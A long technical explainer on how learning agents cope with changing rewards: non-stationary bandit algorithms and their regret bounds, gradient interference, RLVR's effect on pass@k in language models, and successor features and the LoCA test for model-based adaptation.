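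If the rewards change M times, Garivier and Moulines show that sliding-window UCB chooses any given arm when it is not the best at most

C × T ln τ / τ + Mτ + (ln τ)²

times on average, where C is a different constant, which is larger when the gap between the arms is smaller. The first term is the cost of repeatedly checking the arm after forgetting it. The second allows for up to τ rounds of misleading data after each change. For rewards between 0 and 1, they suggest a window of 2√(T ln T / M), which comes to about 7,400 rounds for one change in a million rounds and about 740 for a hundred changes. The regret then grows as √(MT ln T). Discounted UCB does almost as well, at √(MT) ln T. In the simulation with three arms, both wasted much less time than ordinary UCB.

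These bounds assume that the gap between the arms does not depend on the length of the run. Mendelson and Tadmor removed that assumption and found that sliding-window UCB can have regret of order T^(2/3) with at most one change, whatever the window length. A short window keeps discarding the evidence for a small difference between arms, while a long one can keep the learner choosing the wrong arm after a change. Other methods achieve regret of roughly √T on the same problems, so the higher regret comes from the sliding window.

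### A floor under every option

Another family of methods, which includes Hedge, keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it up or down after each reward. A losing option can therefore take as long to recover after the rewards shift as it took to fall. To remedy this, Herbster and Warmuth introduced Fixed Share in 1998, which gives every option a small share of the total weight in each round. Auer and colleagues adapted it to bandits in 2002 as EXP3.S.

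Suppose there are two options and a million rounds, and the share keeps each option's probability from falling below 1 in 2 million. The log odds against an option then can't exceed ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward difference of 1, an option that becomes the better one needs at most about 1,450 rounds to reach equal probability, even if it was worse for the previous 500,000. Without this floor, it would need another 500,000. With the floor, recovery time depends on the logarithm of the floor instead of the length of the earlier training.

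This calculation assumes that the learner sees what both options would have earned. A bandit learner that tried B only once in 2 million rounds would probably never discover that B had improved, so EXP3.S also chooses an arm at random in a small fraction of rounds. With the settings that Garivier and Moulines quote, that fraction is about 0.45% for two arms, one change and a million rounds, or 4,500 random choices. These choices provide evidence of an improvement, and the floor lets the learner respond to it quickly.

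Another 2026 paper, by a different author with the same surname, gives a bound that shows why the learning rate matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, compares the learner with the best sequence of arms that switches at most S times. Leaving constants aside, the regret of EXP3.S with learning rate η is at most

(S + 1) ln T / η + ηKT

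The first term adds a logarithmic amount of regret for recovery in each stretch between switches. The second is the regret from reacting too strongly to individual rewards. Balancing the two gives a regret of about √((S + 1)KT ln T), but the best η depends on S, the number of switches. With two arms and a million rounds, the best η is about 0.0026 for no switches and 0.026 for 99. A designer who doesn't know how often the reward will change therefore can't choose the best η in advance.

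### Rewards that drift

Counting changes is a poor measure of difficulty when rewards drift slightly in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total amount of change, V. In each round they take the largest change in any arm's average reward, and they add these up over the whole run. They prove that the lowest worst-case regret any learner can guarantee grows as

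(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from constants and a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the learner never catches up.

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, explain where the rate comes from. They divide the run into periods of length τ = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), and in each period one arm is better than the rest by √(K/τ). This advantage is so small that the learner can barely identify the best arm before the period ends and the best arm changes. With two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, each period lasts about 12,600 rounds and the best arm is ahead by only 0.013. The learner loses around 160 in reward in each of about 79 periods, or roughly 12,600 in total, leaving constants aside. Restarting a suitable UCB method every τ rounds matches this rate.

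Knowing V can also reduce the exploration needed. If rewards are noiseless and no arm's reward can change by more than V in total, an arm that starts more than 2V behind the best can never overtake it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* uses this rule to discard such arms permanently after one try, which a learner can't safely do without knowing V.

### Looking for changes

Instead of forgetting at a fixed rate, a learner can look for signs of a change and start again when it finds one. In 2019 Auer and colleagues published AdSwitch, the first method to achieve nearly the best possible regret without knowing the number of changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, modified it to create ArmSwitch, which works as follows:

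1. Put all the arms in a "good" set and choose among them at random.
2. Move an arm to the "bad" set once the rewards show with high probability that another arm has been better.
3. Occasionally schedule a run of extra tries for each bad arm, in case it has become the best.
4. When the good set is empty, forget everything and start a new episode.

The third step has to detect changes of unknown size, and small changes take more tries to detect than large ones. In each round of episode s, for each ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, ArmSwitch has probability ε√(s/(KT)) of scheduling about 1/ε² tries of a bad arm. With two arms (K = 2) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), it schedules four tries about once every 2,800 rounds in the first episode, and 256 tries about once every 22,600 rounds. The factor √s makes it explore more after each restart, because past changes are evidence that more will come.

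ArmSwitch also ignores many changes that don't matter. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows as √((S + 1)KT), where S is the number of times the best arm changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) illustrates the difference between changes that matter and those that don't, using two arms whose rewards moved together quickly and separately more slowly. In one example, the best arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. The regret of the learners tested depended on the speed of the separate movements and hardly at all on the speed of the shared ones.

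Suk and Kpotufe (2022) refined this further by counting a shift only when every arm has built up a significant loss since the previous shift. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025) extends the idea to continuous actions, such as setting a price. Each time its learner searches again, it must choose how finely to divide the range of actions, because a finer search finds smaller improvements but takes more trials. The learner's regret grows as T^(2/3) times the cube root of the number of significant shifts, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

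Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, extended change detection from bandits to tasks with many situations and steps. Their method, MASTER, schedules copies of an ordinary learner to run for different lengths of time and always follows the active copy with the shortest scheduled run. Copies with short runs can detect large changes quickly, while those with longer runs can detect smaller changes. MASTER restarts when the rewards no longer fit an unchanging environment.

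The table gives the rates of the main methods, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of arms. M is the number of times the rewards change, S is the number of times the best arm changes, and V is the total amount of change.

| Method | What the designer must know about the changes | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted or sliding-window UCB | M | √(MT), for fixed gaps between arms |
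| EXP3.S | S | √((S + 1)T) |
| Periodic restarts | V | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| AdSwitch | Nothing | √((M + 1)T) |
| ArmSwitch | Nothing | √((S + 1)T) |
| MASTER | Nothing | The smaller of √((M + 1)T) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T |

The constants that these rates leave out can be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's tests can't detect a change in any run shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. With Wei and Luo's proposed settings for two arms, the minimum is 143 billion. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like a learner that restarts at random. In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, methods that used standard statistical tests to detect changes consistently did better than MASTER.

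### Why these methods still obey the limit

Some of these methods need no information about the changes, but Garivier and Moulines's limit still applies to them. They all keep exploring, which adds regret even if nothing ever changes. For an unchanging bandit, they guarantee a regret of about √T, whereas UCB achieves ln T when the gaps are fixed. In the example with a million rounds, their regret is near the balanced choice of about 1,000 in both cases. They adapt to the number of changes, but they can't match UCB's low regret while nothing changes and still respond quickly when an arm they have stopped trying changes.

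*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* measures how much regret increases when a learner has no information about how much the rewards will change. If rewards are noiseless and the learner is told they won't change, it can try each arm once and then stay with the best, so its regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T. Zhang proves that any learner without information about the amount of change must, on some problem, have regret that exceeds the rate for an informed learner by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4), where K is the number of arms. With two arms and a million rounds, that factor is about 27, ignoring constants.

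*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows how much a single learner can still achieve when rewards are noiseless and stay constant over S stretches, with S known. To notice changes in neglected arms in time, the learner generally has to explore at a rate of about √(S/T), where T is the number of rounds. But a rate above 1/√T can make it lose too much compared with the best single arm. For 100 stretches in a million rounds, those rates are 1% and 0.1%.

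Qian and Wei got around this conflict by noticing that extra exploration can recover the reward it loses. If a neglected arm becomes good, a learner that finds it gets more reward than it would have by staying with one arm. Otherwise, the learner doesn't need the extra exploration. Their method learns from the results whether to explore more, and achieves the best rate against both the best single arm and the best arm in each round.

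*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* went further in September 2026. It gives a method whose regret against sequences that switch arms at most S times is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. This holds for every S at once, without knowing S in advance, and even when rewards vary arbitrarily from round to round. The method starts EXP3.S with a low learning rate and runs small tests over intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each test checks whether moving some probability to a particular arm would have earned more reward. When the tests have found enough improvement, the method doubles the learning rate and restarts. The result solves part of a problem that Auer and colleagues left open in 2019.

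Both 2026 results require an oblivious adversary, one that fixes the rewards in advance. Marinov and Zimmert showed in 2021 that no learner can achieve both goals against an adversary that reacts to its choices, and Qian and Wei proved that this remains true without noise. Such an adversary can raise the reward of a neglected arm, then lower it as soon as the learner finds it. The learner then loses reward by exploring and never makes up the loss.

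All these learners have to detect the change themselves, but a designer who deliberately changes an agent's reward knows when it happens and can make the agent explore again, as Denker and Gepperth did with their robot. A UCB learner that restarts when the rewards shift is identical to a fresh agent, so its regret from then on is logarithmic again if the new rewards stay fixed. A bandit learner loses only a few averages when it restarts, whereas an agent with a neural network would also lose whatever else it had learned.

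## How shared parameters make one behaviour suppress another

A bandit learner keeps a separate average for each arm, so a reward from one arm doesn't change its estimates of the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update that improves an agent's behaviour in one situation can worsen it in another. This effect, called interference, can undo old skills and can also lower the probability of an action that the agent will need after the rewards change.

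### Predicting the side effects of an update

The gradient of a quantity is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast the quantity rises as that parameter increases. Suppose an agent gives answer y in situation x. Let A be the answer's advantage and g the gradient of log π(y|x), the logarithm of its probability. With learning rate η, policy gradient changes the parameters by

η × A × g

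Now take a different answer y′ in a different situation x′, and let g′ be the gradient of log π(y′|x′). For a small update, the change in log π(y′|x′) is the sum, over all parameters, of the entry in g′ times the change in that parameter. This gives

change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × A × (g · g′)

where g · g′ is the inner product of the two gradients: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The error in this approximation is of order η². Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, use the formula to study language models, and treat the inner product as a measure of how similar two answers are to a particular model.

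Rewarding y makes y′ more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. A negative advantage reverses both effects, so punishing a wrong answer can also suppress a correct answer with a similar gradient. If the two situations share no parameters, the inner product is zero and neither affects the other.

### Two situations with one shared parameter

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what interference does in a very small example. There are two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns 1 in situation 2, and the wrong action earns 0. The probabilities of the correct action in the two situations are

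J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ each affect one situation. The third, θ₃, is a bias that makes action 1 more likely in both, which helps in situation 1 and hurts in situation 2.

The gradient of log J₁ is (1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1), and the gradient of log J₂ is (1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1). Their inner product is −(1 − J₁)(1 − J₂), which is always negative. Suppose J₁ and J₂ are both 50%, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, with no baseline. The inner product is −0.25, so log J₂ falls by 0.025. J₁ rises to 52.5%, and J₂ falls to about 48.8% although the agent has learned nothing new about situation 2.

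To compare interference at different points in training, Schaul and colleagues divide the inner product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and in this example it is −1/2 whatever the values of the parameters.

If the agent follows the average update from both situations, the probabilities change at the rates

J₁: 2a² − ab

J₂: 2b² − ab

where a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The first term in each line comes from the situation's own rewards and the second from interference. J₁ therefore falls whenever b is more than twice a. For example, if J₁ is 5% and J₂ is 20%, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.044 while J₁ falls at 0.003. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all learning. When both probabilities start close to zero, about 59% of starting points are in a region where only one of them improves, if every ratio between the two is equally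 likely in terms of angle on a graph.

The interference fades once J₂ is close to 1, because b is then close to zero. But by then J₁ has fallen, and it recovers at a rate of about 2a², as slowly as a rare action in the earlier two-action example. Total reward hardly changes while J₁ is so low, so the learning curve plateaus. With J₁ at 1% and J₂ at 99%, total reward rises at a rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both are 50%.

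Schaul and colleagues also ran the example with sampled actions, starting from an average success rate of 10%. In 20% of the on-policy runs, the agent crossed a plateau where total reward rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less. According to the equations, a plateau that flat occurs when one of the probabilities has fallen to about 0.2%. Runs that started with unequal probabilities were more likely to encounter one.

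### Why on-policy data matters

These plateaus arise when interference is combined with an agent that chooses actions from its own policy. When Schaul and colleagues removed the interference by giving each situation its own network or its own table of logits, the very flat plateaus disappeared. They also disappeared when the situations still shared the bias but the agent chose its actions uniformly at random, so that it tried the correct action half the time in both situations, however unlikely its policy made that action.

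Supervised learning, in which the agent is shown the correct action and trained to make it more likely, had the same effect. The interference is still −1/2, but the size of each situation's gradient is now proportional to 1 − J instead of J(1 − J). Situations in which the agent almost always fails therefore get the largest updates, whereas on-policy learning barely updates them. This makes on-policy learning slow to recover a behaviour that interference has made rare.

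A reward shift can put an agent directly on one of these plateaus. Suppose action 2 is at first correct in both situations, and the agent trains until it chooses action 2 99.9% of the time in each. Both situations push the shared bias the same way, so the agent learns faster than it would if each situation had its own bias, taking about 340 units of time instead of 506. Then action 1 becomes correct, but only in situation 1. The two situations now push the bias in opposite directions, so the agent learns more slowly than it would with separate biases, taking about 670 units instead of 506 to return to even odds in situation 1.

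The problem can grow with the number of situations. With eight situations and eight actions, Schaul and colleagues found that the agent typically learned a few behaviours together and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Larger neural networks did not change the basic pattern in the two-situation example. However, Schaul and colleagues caution that many complex tasks show no plateaus. Learning one behaviour can also help the agent learn another, and common training techniques may reduce the interference.

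### Language models and checkable answers

Each question is a new situation for a language model, but the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model before this training is called the base model.

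*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the de facto standard algorithm for RLVR. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO calculates each one's advantage as

(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It therefore doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and the others each have about −0.35.

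If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest questions then contribute nothing to training. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of its groups will be all wrong. The model gets no direct reward signal from those groups, but updates from easier questions still change its parameters.

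Researchers measure the range of questions a model can solve with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. For a question with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k also gives credit for answers the model rarely finds. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

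### What happened to the base model's correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in practice. They trained two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a general model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested them on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and on the Math500 and Minerva problem sets. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks rose steadily under GRPO, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling until training ended at step 500.

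To measure interference, Nguyen and colleagues had the base model answer each training problem four times, then tracked how later updates changed the probabilities of those answers. The updates increasingly lowered the probabilities of the correct answers. They also compared pairs of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on the benchmark problems. The more the probabilities of the earlier checkpoint's correct answers fell between the two checkpoints, the more pass@128 tended to fall. They describe this correlation as strong on all four benchmarks.

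The correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem, because a model's pass@k usually falls when its correct answers become less likely, whatever the reason. The measure also cannot fully distinguish interference between problems from a model settling on one of several correct answers to the same problem.

At first, the Qwen models sometimes solved problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Words worked better on the training problems, and by the end of training the models had almost stopped using code. But code had been more accurate on Minerva. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy there still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

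*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested interference more directly by changing which problems a model trained on. The model trained on one hard problem, either alone or with an easy one. An unrelated easy problem made the model much slower to learn the hard one. A related problem that was just as easy did less harm. In a larger experiment with 256 hard problems, adding 256 easy ones sped up early progress on the hard set, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on those alone.

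### Training only on problems the model gets wrong

If easy problems dominate the updates, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method called SELF, which works as follows:

1. For each problem, generate the model's greedy answer, choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at every step.
2. If that answer is correct, exclude the problem from reward training.
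3. Train on the remaining problems as usual.
4. Penalise the model for making the base model's own answers much less likely.

The penalty is a forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the trained model assigns very low probability to text the base model often writes. Training methods more commonly use the reverse divergence, which gives little weight to answers the trained model has stopped producing.

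The table gives the results on Minerva, with pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Model | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% / 70.7% | 24.0% / 65.1% | 23.1% / 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% / 66.9% | 29.4% / 60.7% | 30.4% / 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% / 49.3% | 15.8% / 50.7% | 17.0% / 57.4% |

At large k, GRPO scored below the base model in ten of twelve comparisons (three models on four benchmarks), while SELF scored above GRPO in all twelve and above the base model in nine. SELF's ordinary accuracy was never more than about two percentage points below GRPO's, and was higher in five cases. Generating the extra greedy answers took time, but training on fewer problems saved about as much.

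SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so these results don't show how much each contributed. The AIME scores are also imprecise because each year's contest has only 30 problems.

### Does RLVR narrow or extend what a model can solve?

The dispute over this question grew out of a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. Cai and colleagues summarise the study as finding that RLVR often raised pass@1 but either left pass@k at large k unchanged or lowered it. On this view, training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find with enough attempts.

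*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that correct answers were mostly lost on problems the base model rarely solved. These answers appeared when the researchers sampled many times, but too rarely to show up reliably in GRPO's small groups. Keeping the model close to the base model on those problems, while training normally on safer ones, preserved the rare correct answers.

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) models training as shifting probability between problem-solving strategies that many problems share. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

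For example, suppose a model can solve 60% of problems only by reasoning in words and the other 40% only by writing code. If it uses each method half the time, its pass@1 is 50%. Using words 90% of the time raises pass@1 to 58%, but lowers success on the code problems from 50% to 10%. Pass@256 would stay close to 100% until the model used code less than about 1% of the time.

The loss isn't inevitable if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. Even when training hurts performance on some problems, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k only if the hardest problems are among them. Liu also proves that pass@k would not fall if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient. This agrees with Schaul and colleagues' finding that separate parameters remove winner-take-all learning. But Liu's model has a fixed list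 of strategies with fixed success rates, so it can't show whether real training creates new strategies.

In some experiments, training does increase pass@k at large k. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared models of two sizes on AIME problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version as k increased, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. Size may not explain the difference, since Nguyen and colleagues found worse interference in their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the smaller one. The cross-domain study also warns that pass@k depends on the settings used to generate answers.

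*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its controlled experiments, RLVR raised pass@128 above the base model's only when the original training data left room for improvement on the task and the RLVR problems were at the edge of the model's ability, neither too easy nor too hard. Many standard mathematics and coding tasks don't meet the first condition, because base models have already seen much similar material.

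Cai and colleagues widened the range of problems a model could solve by adding a teacher's worked solutions to its training. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A model trained with GRPO can therefore gain range, but the worked solutions supplied reasoning that the model had not found by itself.

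The evidence for narrowing is therefore strongest for ordinary RLVR on familiar kinds of problems. The loss varies widely, averaging close to zero in Cai and colleagues' experiments, while some of Nguyen and colleagues' models lost many points.

### Rare answers and unlearnable ones

A fall in pass@k means that a model has become less likely to produce a correct answer, not that it has lost the ability to relearn it. If its success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.1%, the model must generate about 125 groups of eight answers, on average, to get a group that contains a correct one, compared with about seven before. Relearning by GRPO would therefore be much slower even if the network could still learn well from each correct answer.

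Guidance can remove the wait for a first success. Qu and colleagues took problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, gave it the start of a human-written solution to each, and asked it to continue. They rewarded correct continuations but did not train the model to copy the human text. After training on a mixture of problems with and without this help, the model could solve more of them unaided than after ordinary training. This suggests that the model could learn to solve at least some problems despite a success rate near zero.

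Models fail to learn other problems even when correct answers are available. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, between 17% and 30% of these problems stayed below 10% in all three training runs, although the model had produced some correct answers to them. Those answers were no less probable under the initial model than correct answers to the problems it did learn.

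Chen and colleagues tried replaying old correct answers so that every group of eight contained one, and also increased the group size to 64. They then trained a model directly on a larger model's correct answers. None of this made the stubborn problems learnable. The gradients from these problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress elsewhere did not carry over. Chen and colleagues also found little sign that updates from wrong answers were cancelling those from correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran a different test, which tracked the base model's correct answers during training.

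Many correct answers to the stubborn problems were reached through faulty reasoning. Some of a base model's successes in 256 attempts may also be lucky, and losing those would matter less than losing a sound method.

Chen and colleagues used problems that were already hard before RLVR began, so their results don't show that RLVR makes a model less able to learn. Testing that would require training both the base model and the RLVR-trained model on correct answers that RLVR had made rare, with the base model as the fresh-agent baseline. None of these experiments included that comparison.

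## Reusing knowledge of the environment when only the reward changes

When only the reward changes, an agent's actions still have the same effects. A delivery robot sent to a new room can use the same corridors, so it only has to work out a new route. Many agents can't reuse their knowledge of the environment, because training has mixed it with what used to earn reward. An agent that stores the two separately could change its behaviour as soon as it learned the new reward.

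### Model-free and model-based learning

The agents described so far mostly use model-free learning, which means they learn a policy or a value for each action directly from rewards. If turning left has led to a reward of 4, a model-free agent learns that turning left is worth about 4, but not where the path goes or which part of it gave the reward. When that reward changes, the agent has to turn left again, usually many times, to correct the value.

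A model-based agent also learns a model of its environment, often called a world model. One part of the model predicts the next state (the agent's next situation) from the current state and action, and another part predicts the reward. The agent plans by using the model to find the actions that lead to the most reward. After a reward shift, only the reward part is out of date.

Successor features are a compromise between these approaches. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for tasks that differ only in their rewards. The agent predicts what will happen if it follows a particular policy and separately learns how much each event is worth.

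### Splitting value into events and weights

A list of numbers φ, called features, describes each step the agent takes. A feature might be 1 if the agent found food at that step and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected future totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy:

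ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(1) + γφ(2) + γ²φ(3) + …

Here φ(k) stands for the features at the kth step from now, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. Because the weights are the same at every step, the value of an action is simply

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose a simulated animal with discount factor γ = 0.9 stands at a fork. The left path has food at the first step and water at the third. The right path has water at the first and second steps. Food initially gives a reward of 1 and water gives none, so the animal goes left. Then the reward for water rises to 2.

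| Path | Food total | Water total | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.62 |
| Right | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.8 |

The animal finds water on its usual left path, so it can learn the new weight there. Multiplying the stored totals by the new weights then shows that the right path is better, even though the animal hasn't taken it since the change. A bandit learner couldn't do this because it keeps separate averages. But if the left path had no water, the animal wouldn't observe the change, and its weight for water would stay at 0.

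### Choosing among stored policies

The animal makes only one choice, but in most tasks the future totals also depend on the agent's later choices. Each set of successor features therefore describes one policy, and an agent can store a set for every policy it has learned. When the weights change, it calculates each action's value under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals and weights are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them by following different ones in different places.

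They also prove a limit on how far this policy can fall short of the best one. With exact totals and weights, the loss is at most

2 × φmax × d / (1 − γ)

where φmax is the largest possible length of the feature vector and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. For the animal, φmax is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is 40. An animal that found water at every step would earn only 20 in total, so the guarantee is useless here. If d were 0.1, the limit would be 2.

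In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected three kinds of objects in a four-room building, and the rewards for them changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a method that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard model-free method. In another experiment, as a simulated arm trained to reach four targets, it also got better at reaching eight others. The agents had some help in both experiments. In the building, they began a new set of successor features whenever the task changed, so they didn't have to detect the change. The arm's features included its distance to all 12 targets, so they could already express the rewards for the eight new ones.

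Without suitable features, an agent can't represent the new reward. If water becomes harmful at night and no feature records the time of day, no choice of weights will make an animal avoid water only at night. The agent is also limited by the policies it has stored. A policy that never goes near a lake has a total of zero for the lake-water feature, so raising that feature's weight doesn't change the policy's value. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* describes a set of tasks in which successor features led to the same choices as full model-based planning if the agent considered every policy it had experienced in training. If it considered only the policies that had been best for the training tasks, its choices could differ. An agent that keeps only its most successful policies may therefore discard one it needs for a later task.

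Successor features also go out of date if the environment's dynamics change. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies this problem in environments that drift gradually.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

An agent may have a world model and still fail to use it after a reward shift. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to find out, drawing on neuroscience experiments with people and animals. It has three phases:

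1. The agent trains in an environment with two end points, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and nothing else earns any reward. The agent trains until its behaviour settles.
2. The reward for T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every attempt in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it can learn about the drop but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment with the new rewards. At intervals, the experimenters pause training and check whether it heads for T2 from a starting point about halfway between the two.

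In the simplest version, a grid 25 squares long, the discount factor was 0.97, so a reward lost half its value every 23 steps. From almost every square, the agent should therefore head for T1 before the change and for T2 afterwards. A good planner can work out this switch in phase 2, because it has already learned where T2 is and what reward it gives. A model-free agent has to go back and correct its values outside the zone.

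van Seijen and colleagues measured regret as the number of training steps in phase 3, with each step weighted by the share of checks the agent was failing at the time. They also measured a fresh-agent baseline.

| Method | Regret, fresh agent | Regret, agent trained in phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| World model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
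| One-step model, limited planning | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two-step model, limited planning | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five-step model, limited planning | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The agent with full planning headed for T2 from the first check, even when the experimenters made it learn ten times more slowly. Earlier training also helped both model-free methods, because much of what they had learned about reaching T2 was still correct.

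In the last three rows, faster learning on one reward comes with slower adaptation to the next. Looking further ahead reduced regret among fresh agents but greatly increased it after the reward shift, and the five-step agent gained nothing from its earlier training. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on the actions it takes in between, so a five-step model learns the consequences of the old policy, which leads to T1. A one-step model predicts only the effect of a single action, which is the same under any policy.

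van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a model-based agent with a neural network that had set records on Atari games. The task was to drive an underpowered car to one of two end points on a hill. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 15,210 for a fresh MuZero and 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) after the same earlier training. It had therefore kept a lot of useful knowledge, but was still well short of an ideal planner.

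### Why deep world models failed

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it learns to behave almost optimally from starting points throughout the environment while its training is still confined to the zone around T1. In a small grid, three model-based methods learned the first reward about equally well, but only one passed. The method that passed had a one-step model and updated its values for states chosen at random from the whole grid. A method with the same kind of model failed because it updated only the value of its current state, so values outside the zone never changed.

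Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two prominent agents of the time that learned neural world models from images. Each controlled a simulated arm with two targets. Both failed to adapt to the new reward, whether the experimenters kept all the data in the replay buffer or cleared it when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour.

The failure with all the data comes from averaging. Suppose the buffer holds m visits to T1 that paid 4 and n visits that paid 1. A network trained on random samples to minimise its squared error will predict a reward of about

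(4m + n) / (m + n)

This falls below 2, the reward for T2, only when n is more than twice m. After 10,000 visits at the old reward, the agent would need more than 20,000 at the new one before a plan based on the model favoured T2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2, the value an even mix of old and new rewards would give.

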